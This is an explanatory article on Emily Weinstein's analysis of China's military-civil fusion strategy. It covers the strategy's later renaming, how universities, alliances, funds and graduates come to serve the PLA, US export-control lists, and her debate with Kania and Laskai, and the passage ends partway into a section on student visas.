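# Emily Weinstein on China's military-civil fusion strategy and what it means for export controls and investment bans

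## What military-civil fusion is and what Weinstein has written about it

Military-civil fusion (MCF) is the Chinese government's strategy of developing the country's economy and armed forces together by sharing technology, people, money and facilities between them. Since the first Trump administration, the US government has cited MCF as a reason to restrict exports to Chinese companies, bar Americans from investing in some of them and refuse visas to some Chinese students. Emily Weinstein, a US analyst of Chinese technology policy, defined it in her March 2021 *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* as "a holistic approach to national development" under which new inventions advance the economy and the military at the same time. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects US national security.

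Weinstein adopted a description of military-civil fusion by Christopher Ford, a former assistant secretary of state, in which materials, technology, knowledge, talent and money flow freely between military and commercial industry. She wrote that "when (and if)" the Chinese government finished the work, a single system would connect the People's Liberation Army (PLA) with universities, research institutes, state-owned defence firms, commercial companies, manufacturers and government agencies. (The PLA is China's armed forces, and it answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission.) She told the commissioners that this system was far from finished. Her definition therefore describes what China intends, and analysts disagree about how much of it China has carried out.

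### An old aim with a new rank

Chinese leaders have wanted civilian industry to support the PLA since the People's Republic was founded in 1949. Each generation promoted a version of the idea under its own terms, which the US Air Force's Air University has compiled in a *Military-Civil Fusion Lexicon*. In 2012, Hu Jintao, Xi Jinping's predecessor as Party leader, called for a "Chinese-style path" to integrating the two sectors. Under Xi, the standard phrase changed from *junmin jiehe*, civil-military integration, to *junmin ronghe*, military-civil fusion. Xi also took the earlier efforts further, according to The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States*.

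In *Civil-Military Fusion*, Lorand Laskai, then at the Council on Foreign Relations, explained that China needed such a campaign because its large defence state-owned enterprises (companies whose main business includes arms or other military equipment) had walled themselves off from the rest of the economy. This created friction between public and private business in defence, though outsiders tend to assume that Chinese state capitalism removes such friction. Chinese scholars estimated in 2010 that fewer than one in a hundred civilian high-tech firms did any defence work. The country's most inventive companies were growing up outside the arms industry, and the PLA had few ways of reaching them.

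Xi raised the old aim to a national strategy, a step Weinstein dates to 2014–15. In *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2026), an article for The Diplomat, Ryan Martinson, a specialist on the Chinese navy, cites a speech of 12 March 2015 in which Xi called on the country to "deeply implement" the strategy. The 2015 defence white paper and the 13th Five-Year Plan, the national economic plan for 2016–20, each gave MCF its own subsection, and the plan singled out the sea, space and cyberspace for major projects. In 2017 the Party set up a Central Military-Civil Fusion Development Commission with Xi at its head, and provincial commissions followed. One contributor to ChinaFile's *How Should the U.S. Respond to China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy?*, a written exchange among analysts in May 2021, argued that Xi's government began to think seriously about the strategy only in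 2016–17. The two dates are compatible, because MCF became a national strategy about two years before the offices and detailed plans were in place.

Of those plans, Weinstein relies most on the 13th Five-Year Special Plan for military-civil fusion in science and technology, which the Chinese government issued in April 2017.

### Spin-on and spin-off

The special plan was meant to move technology in both directions. In spin-on (*mincanjun*), civilian firms and institutions supply technology or work to the military. Weinstein's example is Ziyan, a private drone maker that exhibited armed swarming drones in 2019. The company claimed that the drones used artificial intelligence to steer, find targets and carry out attacks. The exhibit and the claim show a private company building weapons and looking for military customers, but they do not prove that the PLA bought the drones or that they worked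 as described.

Spin-off (*junzhuanmin*) is the movement of military technology into civilian use. For example, a subsidiary of a research institute within China Shipbuilding Industry Corporation, a leading state-owned defence enterprise, developed a vehicle for safety inspection and rescue after accidents at chemical plants. In December 2018 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology included the vehicle in a catalogue of 150 military technologies for civilian use.

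To encourage spin-on, the planners wanted to adjust the rules on market access so that inventive civilian organisations could take part in defence research. To encourage spin-off, they proposed gradually bringing defence laboratories and equipment into a unified national research system that civilian scientists could also use. Both depend on dual-use technology, which has civilian and military applications. Spin-on worries US export control officials because a component sold to a civilian company can end up in a weapon. Spin-off receives less attention in Washington, but it matters to Weinstein's account because Chinese military experts regard it as crucial to the survival of the old defence enterprises, many of which badly need modernising.

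### Why civilian plans matter

Weinstein treats MCF as a broad national strategy rather than an arms programme. In her testimony, she wrote that a successful strategy would run through all of China's other national priorities, including innovation, education, poverty alleviation and defence. She made the same point two months later in ChinaFile. Another participant in that exchange added that the strategy focuses on improvements inside China, in manufacturing, schooling, social services and public safety as well as the armed forces' dealings with civilian suppliers.

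Laskai found that fusion was part of nearly every major initiative since Xi took power in 2012, including the national plan for artificial intelligence and Made in China 2025, a programme for upgrading the country's manufacturing. The government hoped to strengthen dual-use innovation in industries including aviation, aerospace, automation and information technology. These initiatives look like the industrial policy that many governments run, so an analyst who reads only defence documents will miss much of the strategy.

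However, if a strategy this broad includes poverty relief, knowing that something is part of it does little to help an official decide whether to block a particular sale. Weinstein recognized this problem, but she opposed some people in Washington who wanted a single definition of MCF for the whole US government. She argued that a definition short enough to use would be nearly impossible to write, and that imposing one would hamper departments with different legal powers. She instead proposed a standing working group in which agencies would compare what they knew and each would handle the parts of MCF within its remit.

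### The disappearance of the term

Chinese officials promoted MCF for about five years and then stopped using the term. The premier's annual report to the legislature mentioned it every year from 2014 to 2019 but not in 2020, as Matt Ho reported in the South China Morning Post (*Has China gone into stealth mode with its military-civil fusion plans?*). The Party's recommendations for the 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021–25, also left it out. Alex Stone and Peter W. Singer, writing in Defense One (2021), noted that the drafters had substituted "unity between the PLA and the people", an echo of Mao Zedong, but kept the long-term goal that Xi had set in 2017. Neither the full plan, from March 2021, nor the 15th Five-Year Plan, which the government released on 13 March 2026, mentions MCF.

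The phrase "integrated national strategic system and capabilities" has replaced "military-civil fusion". Tai Ming Cheung of the University of California San Diego shortens it to "national strategic integration", the title of his 2023 paper. Xi first used the full phrase in 2017, at a meeting of the central fusion commission. Cheung counted fewer than 20 mentions a year, on average, in major Chinese media and on the defence ministry's website between 2017 and 2021, but 127 in the first nine months of 2023. Most of the rise came after Xi discussed the idea with military delegates to the legislature that March. His priorities for it went beyond technology transfer to include strategic reserves, infrastructure and closer alignment of economic and defence planning.

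Analysts differ slightly on how MCF relates to national strategic integration. Cheung calls national strategic integration a larger successor to MCF. Jessica Liao and Joshua Arostegui of the US Army War College, in *Can the 15th Five-Year Plan Fix the People's Liberation Army's Procurement Bottlenecks?* (2026), treat MCF as one part of it. In practice the two overlap heavily. Cheung quotes an expert at the PLA's National Defense University as saying that the central fusion commission has been responsible for designing and supervising the new system.

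Chapter 56 of the 2026 plan has the new phrase in its title. In EUCLERA's English translation of the *15th Five-Year Plan*, the government promises to coordinate military and civilian planning, share resources, make technical standards compatible and improve the channel through which the military adopts advanced civilian technology. The last of these amounts to spin-on, though the plan doesn't use that term. In *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* (2026), K. Tristan Tang reports that the Chinese text uses the term "green channels" for it, a first in a five-year plan under Xi. Tang takes this as a hint that the ordinary channels still do not work well. Tang cites Weinstein's 2021 testimony to explain spin-on and spin-off.

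A second expression, "new quality combat forces", spread through official writing in late 2025. It refers to the integration of emerging technologies with military capabilities, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *New Quality Combat Forces Underpin Military Modernization*. The term is narrower than MCF because it does not cover schools or poverty.

Martinson thinks the policy did not change along with the vocabulary, and has a good deal of evidence. The Party kept the MCF strategy in its charter when it revised the document in 2022. Erik Quam, in China Brief (2025), rates it as perhaps the most significant of the seven national strategies listed there. Shandong province's fusion commission was still operating in 2025. In Qingdao, a civilian laboratory and the PLA Navy Submarine Academy founded a Joint Laboratory for Maritime Military-Civil Fusion in 2016. It is now called the Joint Laboratory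 for Applied Marine Science and Technology, and its work continues. Companies have also dropped the term. In 2024, The Wire China's *China's Military-Civil Defusion* identified at least 18 listed companies that had taken money from the national fusion fund and later deleted the characters for "military-civil fusion" from the fund's name in their shareholder reports, or replaced them with asterisks.

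This is strong evidence that the Chinese government kept the strategy but hid the label. Cheung reaches the same conclusion and attributes the censorship, which he dates to 2019, to growing foreign criticism. The evidence is much weaker on how vigorously officials now pursue the strategy, because an office can stay open and do little. Martinson also claims more than his evidence supports when he infers that an unpublished national fusion plan for 2021–25 "almost certainly" exists, since he relies on an appendix from Guangdong province that announces a provincial plan. Liao and Arostegui note that a draft law on MCF has circulated since 2018 without being published.

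The US government has kept the old name. The Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025) still describes MCF as a current initiative. Because of the change, anyone vetting a Chinese company who searches recent filings for "military-civil fusion" may find nothing even where the connection exists. Weinstein warned the commission in 2021 that Beijing would make surface-level changes to appease foreign audiences while pursuing its own agenda. She was talking about Chinese behaviour in general, but the warning fits this case well.

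### Weinstein's work and the three US lists

Weinstein worked for Pointe Bello, a strategic intelligence firm, before joining Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington research centre, according to ChinaFile's profile, *Emily Weinstein*. At CSET she studied Chinese research institutions, the movement of scientists and technology transfer. She then became a senior policy adviser at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls. She now directs the Technology and Innovation team at the commission that heard her testimony, according to the commission's page *Emily Weinstein*.

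Weinstein's main texts on MCF appeared within about six months. In December 2020, she and Ryan Fedasiuk published *Universities and the Chinese Defense Technology Workforce*, a CSET study of where graduates of leading Chinese universities go to work. In early 2021, she published an article in Foreign Policy, *Don't Underestimate China's Military-Civil Fusion Efforts*, whose title gives its argument. The testimony is dated 19 March 2021 and the ChinaFile exchange 22 May 2021. Also in 2021, she co-wrote an analysis of Section 1260H, the legal basis for one of the lists described below.

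After that, her work turned mostly to export controls, Chinese access to cloud computing and US investment in Chinese technology, judging by the 2022 and 2023 publications on CSET's page *Emily S. Weinstein*. One of them proposes basing a ban on AI investment on the end user, the organisation that finally receives and uses a product, technology or investment. The page's descriptions of her work after the ChinaFile exchange do not mention MCF, and she appears to have published nothing on it under her own name since 2024. The commission's reports are collective work and do not show her personal views. She therefore made her arguments about MCF as a think-tank researcher, mostly at a time when Chinese officials had only just stopped using the term.

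Three US government lists come up repeatedly in the debate she joined:

- The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations to which specified exports need a licence.
- The Pentagon's Section 1260H list, which Congress required in a 2021 defence law, names "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States.
- The Treasury Department's CMIC List names Chinese military-industrial complex companies whose securities US persons may not buy.

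The CMIC List did not yet exist when Weinstein testified. The investment ban she discussed came from a November 2020 executive order that relied on an older Pentagon list of "Communist Chinese military companies." In June 2021, President Biden replaced that list with the Treasury's CMIC List as the basis for the ban.

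## How civilian firms, universities and graduates come to serve the military

The three US lists name particular organisations, so the officials who compile them need to know how an apparently civilian body comes to work for the PLA. In her 2021 testimony, Weinstein described four tools the Chinese government uses for this: companies owned by universities, industry alliances, investment funds, and programmes for training and recruiting people. Her evidence varies widely. In some cases she found a record of a transfer to a defence organisation, such as a sale or the hiring of a graduate. In others she found only a shared owner or a shared membership, which makes a transfer easier but does not show that one took place. She acknowledged the gap, writing of the university companies that it is "difficult to measure their success at this stage".

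### Companies owned by universities

Many leading Chinese universities have holding companies, which own businesses that turn university research into products. Weinstein reported that many of these holding companies are heavily involved in defence research and production. She thought it misleading to compare them to the investments that American universities such as MIT make in companies, because Chinese universities are much more beholden to their government and the Party than American ones are to Washington.

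Weinstein's first example is Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the Seven Sons of National Defense. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs these seven universities, which have long-standing ties to the defence industry. When she testified, Northwestern Polytechnical owned ten subsidiaries outright through an asset management company. The university described one of them, Xi'an Overland Science and Technology, as dealing in everything from computer software to chemical and biological products. A foreign supplier could easily mistake it for an ordinary trading company.

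The US Commerce Department put Xi'an Overland on the Entity List in August 2020. Officials had evidence that it had acquired, and tried to acquire, American goods for PLA programmes and for a party already on the list, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020). This is the strongest case in Weinstein's account of university companies because it concerns purchases, although the bureau did not publish its evidence or name the listed party. Northwestern Polytechnical is an obvious candidate because it was already on the list by 2016, when the Commerce Department widened the university's licence requirement to include low-sensitivity goods (Federal Register, *Revisions to the Entity List*, 2016). But many other organisations were also on the list, and the bureau did not mention the university.

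The evidence on another subsidiary, the Shenzhen Northwest Industrial Technology Research Institute, is weaker. Until 2011 the university co-owned it with a subsidiary of AVIC, the state-owned aircraft maker and a leading defence enterprise. The AVIC subsidiary then transferred its 45 percent stake to the university, which became the sole owner. The remaining defence connection is a similarly named institute that helps oversee the Shenzhen company. That institute's founders included the provincial and city governments, the national defence-industry regulator of the time and several military companies.

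Weinstein concluded that some Chinese universities are "merely a few degrees of separation" from military enterprises and share funding sources and financial interests with them. That describes the network fairly, but AVIC's subsidiary had given up its stake ten years before she testified, and she cited no product or technology that passed through the Shenzhen company.

Tsinghua University, China's top-ranked university, is not one of the Seven Sons, so outsiders have less reason to suspect its companies. Its holding company, Tsinghua Holdings, dates from 2003. Weinstein listed four main subsidiaries, including the technology company Tongfang. In its 2019 annual report, Tongfang told investors it had invested in a company that would develop Tsinghua's research on microscopic mechanical devices and advance "the marine defense industry". A Tongfang subsidiary, Tongfang Industry, made products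 including command-and-control equipment, satellite navigation systems and chemical defence equipment.

Tongfang also reported in 2020 that Tongfang Industry paid no value-added tax on its sales of designated military products. This is good evidence that Tongfang Industry sold to military customers, since the exemption is worth nothing without sales. It doesn't show how much the company sold or whether Tsinghua's research went into the products. Foreign partners who read only English would probably miss such details. Weinstein cited CSET research finding that Chinese organisations are more likely to omit or obscure information in English than in Chinese.

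Caixin Global's *Under Pressure From Beijing, Prestigious University Cuts Stake in Another Firm* (April 2019) reported that Tsinghua Holdings planned to sell 21 percent of Tongfang, most of its stake, to an investment unit of China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC) for 7 billion yuan. The sale would give the CNNC unit control of Tongfang, according to Dacheng, the law firm that advised the buyer. Weinstein still listed Tongfang under Tsinghua Holdings two years later. If the sale had closed by the time of the 2020 tax report, the exempt sales were made by a company already under the control of CNNC, a state-owned defence enterprise.

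CNNC certainly had control by August 2023, when Technovator International (2023) told the Hong Kong stock exchange that CNNC wholly owned both of the Tongfang shareholders involved in a planned share transfer. Tongfang's *2023 Annual Report Summary* (2024) lists nuclear technology, smart energy and digital information as its main businesses. It still needed to file a valuation with CNNC in order to sell a subsidiary in December 2025, as it explained in its *Notice on the Public Sale of Tongfang Industrial Information Technology* (2025). (That subsidiary is not Tongfang Industry, despite the similar name.)

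Tsinghua then gave up the holding company as well. Che Pan's *China's Tsinghua University to cut off debt-laden investment arm* reported that the university would transfer Tsinghua Holdings to Sichuan province's state asset agency for free, subject to regulatory approval. The holding company had borrowed heavily to expand in semiconductors, and since 2018 the central government had been pressing universities to shed businesses and focus on education. This campaign has weakened the first of Weinstein's four tools for reasons that have little to do with defence, but Tongfang still ended up closer to the arms industry than before.

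### Industry alliances

Industry alliances bring companies, universities and government bodies together to share research and find partners. Weinstein wrote that a ministry, another government office or a military body usually leads them, and that their members often include state-owned enterprises, private firms and institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Some have names that don't suggest defence work, such as the China Robot Industry Alliance and the 5G Commercial Industry Alliance, so a foreign company that finds a Chinese partner on a membership list may assume the alliance is only a trade association.

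In the examples Weinstein examined closely, the purpose is more explicit. In July 2017, universities in Shaanxi province formed an alliance to coordinate their work on MCF. Its members ranged from local vocational schools to the PLA Rocket Force Engineering University and the Air Force Engineering University. They held the opening ceremony at the Xi'an Weapons Base, a centre the province had set up with the state-owned arms maker NORINCO. Weinstein included Northwestern Polytechnical among the alliance's "top civilian universities", although elsewhere in the same testimony she counted it among the Seven Sons.

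A second Shaanxi alliance, formed in October 2018, connects nuclear companies with research institutions. Xi'an Jiaotong University, a prominent civilian university, belongs to it alongside the China Development Bank and a national nuclear investment fund. Its founders wanted to speed up cooperation in production, research and the movement of skilled people.

An electronics group owned by the city of Mianyang, in Sichuan, has led a high-tech alliance since April 2016. Official statements said the alliance aimed to share research resources, apply dual-use technology and ensure the "smooth completion" of research and production for major weapons. A local university co-sponsors the alliance's technology transfer office. Mianyang also hosts the China Academy of Engineering Physics, the country's main nuclear weapons laboratory, and one of the MCF demonstration bases where the government brings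 laboratories, companies and investors together in one place.

These alliances are plainly intended to support weapons work. But Weinstein's evidence consists of membership lists, official announcements and statements of purpose, and she did not identify a technology that moved from a civilian member to a military one. Export control officials can use the membership lists to decide which universities to investigate, but not to establish what those universities have supplied.

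### Investment funds

In its 2017 special plan, the government asked central and local authorities to invest more in MCF and encouraged private investors to join them. The Ministry of Finance and the defence-industry regulator launched a national fund the following year. As of September 2020, the fund totalled 150 billion yuan (about $22 billion at the time), including 56 billion yuan in its first phase.

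Besides the finance ministry, the fund's shareholders include AVIC, CNNC, NORINCO, two state-owned aerospace corporations and the nuclear weapons laboratory at Mianyang. A company that takes the fund's money therefore has an investor whose own shareholders include makers of aircraft, missiles and warheads. The company's share register would list the fund, one of many state investment funds in China, but not the fund's shareholders.

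Weinstein gave the fund's size and shareholders but named none of its investments. In 2024, an investigation by The Wire China identified some listed companies that had taken money from the fund, which is partly military-owned. These investments alone don't show whether the companies supplied technology to the military, because a company can accept state capital and never make anything for the PLA.

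The national fund is easy to confuse with the older Guohua Military-Civil Integration Development Fund. Several state-owned military enterprises set up the Guohua fund in 2016 with 30.2 billion yuan, according to Industrial Bank's *IB Participated in Establishing Military-Civilian Integration Fund* (2016). It planned to invest partly in reorganising the defence groups' own businesses, so some of the money would stay within the arms industry without involving civilian firms. The fund was still active in January 2025, when CNNC SUFA Technology's *Plan to Issue Shares and Purchase Assets* (2025) listed it among the sellers. The filing used the fund's full Chinese name, including the characters for "military-civil fusion", so the term is not censored in every company filing.

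### Graduates and scholarships

In their December 2020 study of the fourth tool, people, Fedasiuk and Weinstein examined employment data for 2019 graduates of 45 elite Chinese universities, along with Ministry of Education documents on training projects with private companies. They found that defence state-owned enterprises had directly hired about 6,000 graduates from 29 of the universities. Three quarters of these graduates came from the Seven Sons. The enterprises hired far more people with advanced degrees than with bachelor's degrees.

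The study is firmer evidence than a membership list because it shows skilled people entering the arms industry. It covers only leading universities in one year and does not count graduates who reached defence work through a private supplier or a later change of job, so it cannot give a national total.

Weinstein cited the result as spin-on "in action". That description fits the remaining quarter of hires, roughly 1,500 people from other universities, better than it fits those from the Seven Sons, which were supplying the defence industry long before Xi made MCF a national strategy. Fedasiuk and Weinstein also concluded that the vast majority of China's civilian universities appear to have at least some connection to the defence industry. The concentration of hiring in seven universities is therefore more useful for screening partners than whether a university has any connection at all.

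Foreign companies have worked with the Seven Sons regardless. Fedasiuk and Weinstein identified 13 US companies, including Google, Intel and Microsoft, whose Chinese subsidiaries or joint ventures had training programmes or partnerships with these universities. In 2018 and 2019 the projects mainly involved training teachers and designing courses in machine learning, big data and chip design. Some of the companies may not have understood whom they were helping, but Weinstein doubted that this explained every case. She pointed to the American chip-design firm Synopsys, which had apparently held a training session at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology.

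The government also recruits some students for defence work before they graduate. Since 2005, its National Defense Science and Technology Scholarship has paid students 10,000 yuan per academic year. The industry ministry awards 2,000 scholarships a year: 1,200 to undergraduates, 700 to master's students and 100 to doctoral students. In return, recipients must work in the defence science and technology industry for at least five years after graduation. Applicants must support the leadership of the Communist Party, and students who make "anti-Party or anti-socialist remarks" break their contract. Weinstein noted that comparable US government fellowships require no such allegiance.

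Universities receive "demand plans" listing available jobs. The Beijing Institute of Technology's plan for 2020 listed 152 openings, including one for a mechanical engineer at AVIC's Shenyang aircraft works and others at an institute within the nuclear weapons laboratory. The Commerce Department added the university to the Entity List that December for acquiring American goods for PLA programmes, according to the law firm Covington's *Commerce Department Adds 77 Companies and Individuals to the Entity List* (2020).

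Lanzhou University had 14 openings in 2019, mostly in the nuclear industry. The employers included a uranium enrichment company and Hainan Nuclear Power, an electricity producer, so a scholarship holder could meet the five-year obligation at a civilian power station. Weinstein did not report how many of these jobs the universities filled. The work obligation is still the most direct mechanism in her testimony, because it binds a named person to the defence industry for a fixed time.

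Vocational colleges train technicians for similar work. Xingtai Polytechnic College in Hebei province belonged to the PLA's logistics department from 1979 to 1991. It is now largely civilian but still teaches students to maintain and repair military equipment.

### Private drone makers

Private companies may also take up defence work because they expect to find customers there. Weinstein gives two examples, Ziyan, which makes the armed swarming drones, and Lingkong Technologies. Lingkong's chief executive, Duan Xiaojun, told China Economic Weekly in 2019 that MCF had greatly helped the country's drone industry and increased both the demand for military drones and their variety. He added that military companies had approached Lingkong about working together.

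An outsider could mistake either firm for an ordinary commercial drone maker, since neither began as a state-owned arms company. Neither Ziyan's exhibit nor Lingkong's case proves a sale to the PLA. Duan had reason to praise government policy and advertise demand for the company's products, and an approach from a military company is not a contract. The two cases support Weinstein's more modest claim that MCF was attracting firms from outside the traditional state sector.

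### The Chinese Academy of Sciences

The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research organisation with 115 institutes and about 71,000 employees, has several of these links to the military. Weinstein mentioned it only briefly in 2021 but later co-wrote a CSET report on it. *Fueling China's Innovation* (McFaul, Dohmen and colleagues, 2024) traces the academy's weapons work back to the nuclear bomb, missile and satellite programmes of the 1950s and 1960s. In 1965 the Party assigned the academy to develop a guidance computer for long-range missiles. Six of its institutes worked on the project and in 1975 formed the 771 Institute, which became an important supplier of computing and microelectronics products to the PLA. The telecommunications company ZTE grew out of the 771 Institute in the early 1980s.

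This is a documented case of a research organisation supplying the military, and it began decades before MCF had its name. The academy's more recent activities are harder to interpret. The academy and some of its universities and institutes have their own investment companies. Its Institute of Computing Technology helped launch the supercomputer maker Sugon and the chip designers Cambricon and Loongson, all of which are now on the Entity List. The institute is also listed, for acquiring American goods in support of military modernisation. But it also gave Lenovo's founders their first money in 1984, and Lenovo became one of the world's largest makers of consumer electronics, so a company's origins alone are a poor guide to what it does.

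Companies are also listed for reasons other than supplying the PLA. The speech-recognition company iFLYTEK came out of one of the academy's universities, and that university's holding company is its fourth-largest shareholder. But the Commerce Department listed iFLYTEK for its part in the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, so the listing is not evidence that it supplied the PLA.

The academy has continued to finance new companies while the US government has restricted more of its network. Hanna Dohmen, a co-author of the CSET report, told the US-China commission in February 2025 that one of the academy's venture capital arms had invested in more than 470 technology companies by April 2024. They included Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese AI developer, which the Commerce Department added to the Entity List in January 2025. Dohmen also said the academy had set up an alliance between Sugon and seven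 of its own institutes to make Sugon more competitive in high-performance and cloud computing. That aim is commercial, but the same computers can serve military research. McFaul and colleagues wrote that more work was needed to establish how much the academy contributes to technology transfer overall. Their examples mostly concern transfers from laboratories to industry.

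## Weinstein's case against underestimating the strategy and against overstating it

Chinese firms, universities and graduates do some work for the PLA, but analysts disagree about how much they do and how much it should worry the US government. Weinstein joined this debate in February 2021 with a Foreign Policy article in which she argued that a report by Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai underestimated MCF. By May she was also warning US officials against overstating it.

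### Kania and Laskai's four myths

Kania and Laskai set out their case in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In a summary for Defense One (2021), they acknowledged that Chinese companies had several times acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the military. But they objected that American officials talked about military-civil fusion (MCF) as if China had already achieved it. They listed four myths: that Xi invented MCF, that it gave China a clear military advantage over the United States, that Chinese law obliged companies to take part, and that nearly every Chinese company already did.

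The third myth is that Chinese companies and researchers must share technology with the military "under penalty of law", as Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, declared in January 2020. Kania and Laskai found no such law. The investor Peter Thiel had pointed to a constitutional amendment, but he apparently meant the Party's charter, which binds only Party members and merely lists MCF among several strategies. China's National Security Law does require companies to safeguard national security. An official could stretch that duty to cover weapons research, though Kania and Laskai doubted that this would work as a regular method.

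They conceded that the Chinese state doesn't need a law to force a company to hand over a technology the state badly wants. However, a modern weapon has tens of thousands of components from thousands of suppliers, and officials cannot get that many companies to work together by threatening them. Companies also stall. When the internet regulator asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, Didi hesitated and then supplied it on paper, which made the data harder to use.

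Kania and Laskai cited an estimate by Chinese experts that 2 percent of private high-tech companies did defence work in 2019, only slightly more than in 2010, and mainly in auxiliary roles. They also reported that more than 35 MCF investment funds had been set up since 2015, with a planned total of $68.5 billion. But Chinese officials often announce the sum they hope to raise rather than the sum raised, and some funds may only return money to the state-owned arms makers. Kania and Laskai concluded that Chinese leaders promoted fusion so insistently because earlier attempts had failed.

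They also saw some hypocrisy in American complaints. Chinese scholars also use the term "military-civil fusion" for the American system, which they consider the most advanced in the world. The PLA's "rapid-response" group in Shenzhen, which looks for commercial technology with military uses, resembles the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit.

### Weinstein's reply

Weinstein agreed that the strategy was incomplete, but she argued in her Foreign Policy article that China's current capabilities and intentions matter more than its distance from the final goal. Her example was BGI, the world's largest genomics company. Reuters had reported in late January 2021 that BGI was working with the Chinese military, and Weinstein wrote that the company was probably giving the military access to foreign genetic data.

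BGI is a good example of why an unfinished strategy can still matter, because one company with a large enough database could be valuable to the PLA regardless of what the other 98 percent of firms do. But it is not evidence about those firms, and the claim about foreign data is an inference from the collaboration.

Weinstein also objected to likening China's system to America's, because the comparison ignores the Party's power over companies. She cited the journalist Zach Dorfman, who quoted a former senior CIA official as saying that the technology company Tencent does not take everyday direction from the Ministry of State Security but helps whenever the security services need it. The official was describing intelligence work, so the remark doesn't show that Tencent supplies the PLA.

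Kania and Laskai also wrote that China lacks the rule of law that protects American companies from their government. They saw this as a handicap, because companies that fear losing their technology to a state-owned rival have a reason to avoid defence work. Weinstein saw the state's power over companies as a source of access. These views conflict less than they seem to, because each fits a different kind of help. Officials can pressure a company into handing over a genetic database in a single transfer, but they would find it much harder to force engineers to spend years designing good missile components.

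### Figures on progress and barriers

The following month, Weinstein gave the US-China commission several figures relevant to the dispute. The one that best supports her side is the number of private companies qualified for defence contracts. CCID, a state-owned Chinese think tank, reported in 2019 that this number had grown from over 500 in 2013 to more than 2,300, citing data from the PLA's equipment department. Weinstein thought the real number of private participants was higher, because only some of them need the licences.

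A fourfold increase in six years is substantial, but a qualified company may compete for work and still never win any. The increase is also compatible with Kania and Laskai's estimate of 2 percent, since China has so many high-tech companies.

The licensing rules help explain why the share stayed low. Chinese critics of the system described companies that had to maintain secrecy qualifications for three years before they could apply for the other licences. Until 2017 a civilian firm needed up to four licences. The military then merged two, shortening the process by about six months. Kania and Laskai added that the licences can cost up to 1 million yuan (about $141,000) and that the rules exclude companies with foreign investors, even those from Hong Kong. Few start-ups can wait years for a first sale, and many of China's best-known technology companies have foreign shareholders. These barriers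 support Kania and Laskai's argument, although the 2017 reform shows that the government was trying to lower them.

Spin-off was slow too. In 2017 China's defence patent office released 2,346 declassified patents for civilian use. Jiang Luming, a Chinese scholar of MCF, calls many of the country's defence patents "sleeping beauties" because nobody has exploited their commercial potential. A 2019 Chinese analysis estimated that 15 percent of defence-derived technologies reach commercial use in China, compared with 50 to 60 percent in developed countries.

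That gap is the clearest support in Weinstein's testimony for Kania and Laskai's argument. She concluded that progress "has nonetheless moved in the desired direction", and that analysts of so large an undertaking should watch for signs of progress rather than completion. Only the supplier count shows change over time, because it covers more than one date. The 15 percent figure is a single observation, and the release of patents doesn't show that any company used them.

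Kania later moved some way towards Weinstein's position. In *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, Kania (2023) told the same commission that the scope and scale of China's effort were "probably on track to exceed comparable American initiatives". She still called the results uneven, with more progress in emerging industries than in traditional defence sectors, and still doubted that coercion could work on a large scale.

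### Who wins the PLA's AI contracts

Contract records are a better test than licences because they show what the PLA agreed to buy. The CSET study *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. The purchases included language models, autonomous vehicles, logistics systems and simulators, and 1,560 organisations won at least one contract.

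McFaul and colleagues sorted the 338 organisations that won two or more contracts into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not report any state ownership. The 243 nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, and two thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010.

Among contracts with a published value, state-owned enterprises won the most money, at $242.9 million, compared with $100.8 million for nontraditional vendors and $43.4 million for research institutions. Their average contract was worth about $747,000, more than four times the average for a nontraditional vendor. Eleven of the fifteen organisations with the most contracts were state-owned enterprises or research institutions tied to the defence sector.

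The results therefore support Weinstein on participation, since many private companies from outside the old arms industry now sell to the PLA. They also support Kania and Laskai's view that state-owned firms still dominate. Nontraditional vendors won 61 percent of the contracts for which they were listed as bidders, and state-owned enterprises won 63 percent of theirs, which is evidence against the older picture of a closed market. But the notices name only the three most competitive bidders, so a private company that regularly finished fourth would not have those losses counted.

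There are other reasons for caution. The data McFaul and colleagues used included no classified contracts, and they expected many of the nontraditional vendors to have indirect or hidden ties to the state. The most successful of these vendors, iFlytek Digital, was a subsidiary of the speech-recognition company iFlytek until 2021, and iFlytek executives were among the ultimate beneficiaries of its new ownership. Commercial companies lead in AI, so the results may not hold for ships or aircraft. McFaul and colleagues also had no comparable data from before 2023, and they said it was unclear whether MCF policy had caused private firms to take part.

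The PLA does seem to want more such suppliers. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, a 2026 follow-up, covers the PLA's requests for proposals, including some for gait-recognition systems and tools for making and detecting deepfakes. Its researchers were struck by how openly the PLA described sensitive capabilities, and thought it was probably trying to reach commercial vendors outside the traditional defence industry. The requests are evidence of intention, which Weinstein had argued should count, but they do not show that anyone delivered the technology.

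### The visa proclamation and the TikTok statement

If MCF is a real and growing problem, the US government may be tempted to cite it in support of any restriction on China. Weinstein and her critics disagreed about whether the government had already done this with student visas. In May 2020 President Trump issued a proclamation denying entry to certain Chinese students and researchers with ties to institutions involved in MCF. By September the government had cancelled about 1,000 visas.

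In Foreign Policy, Weinstein defended the proclamation as narrow. She cited an estimate that it would affect 3,000 to 5,000 people, about 1 percent of Chinese students in the United States. She also described US policy as largely targeted.

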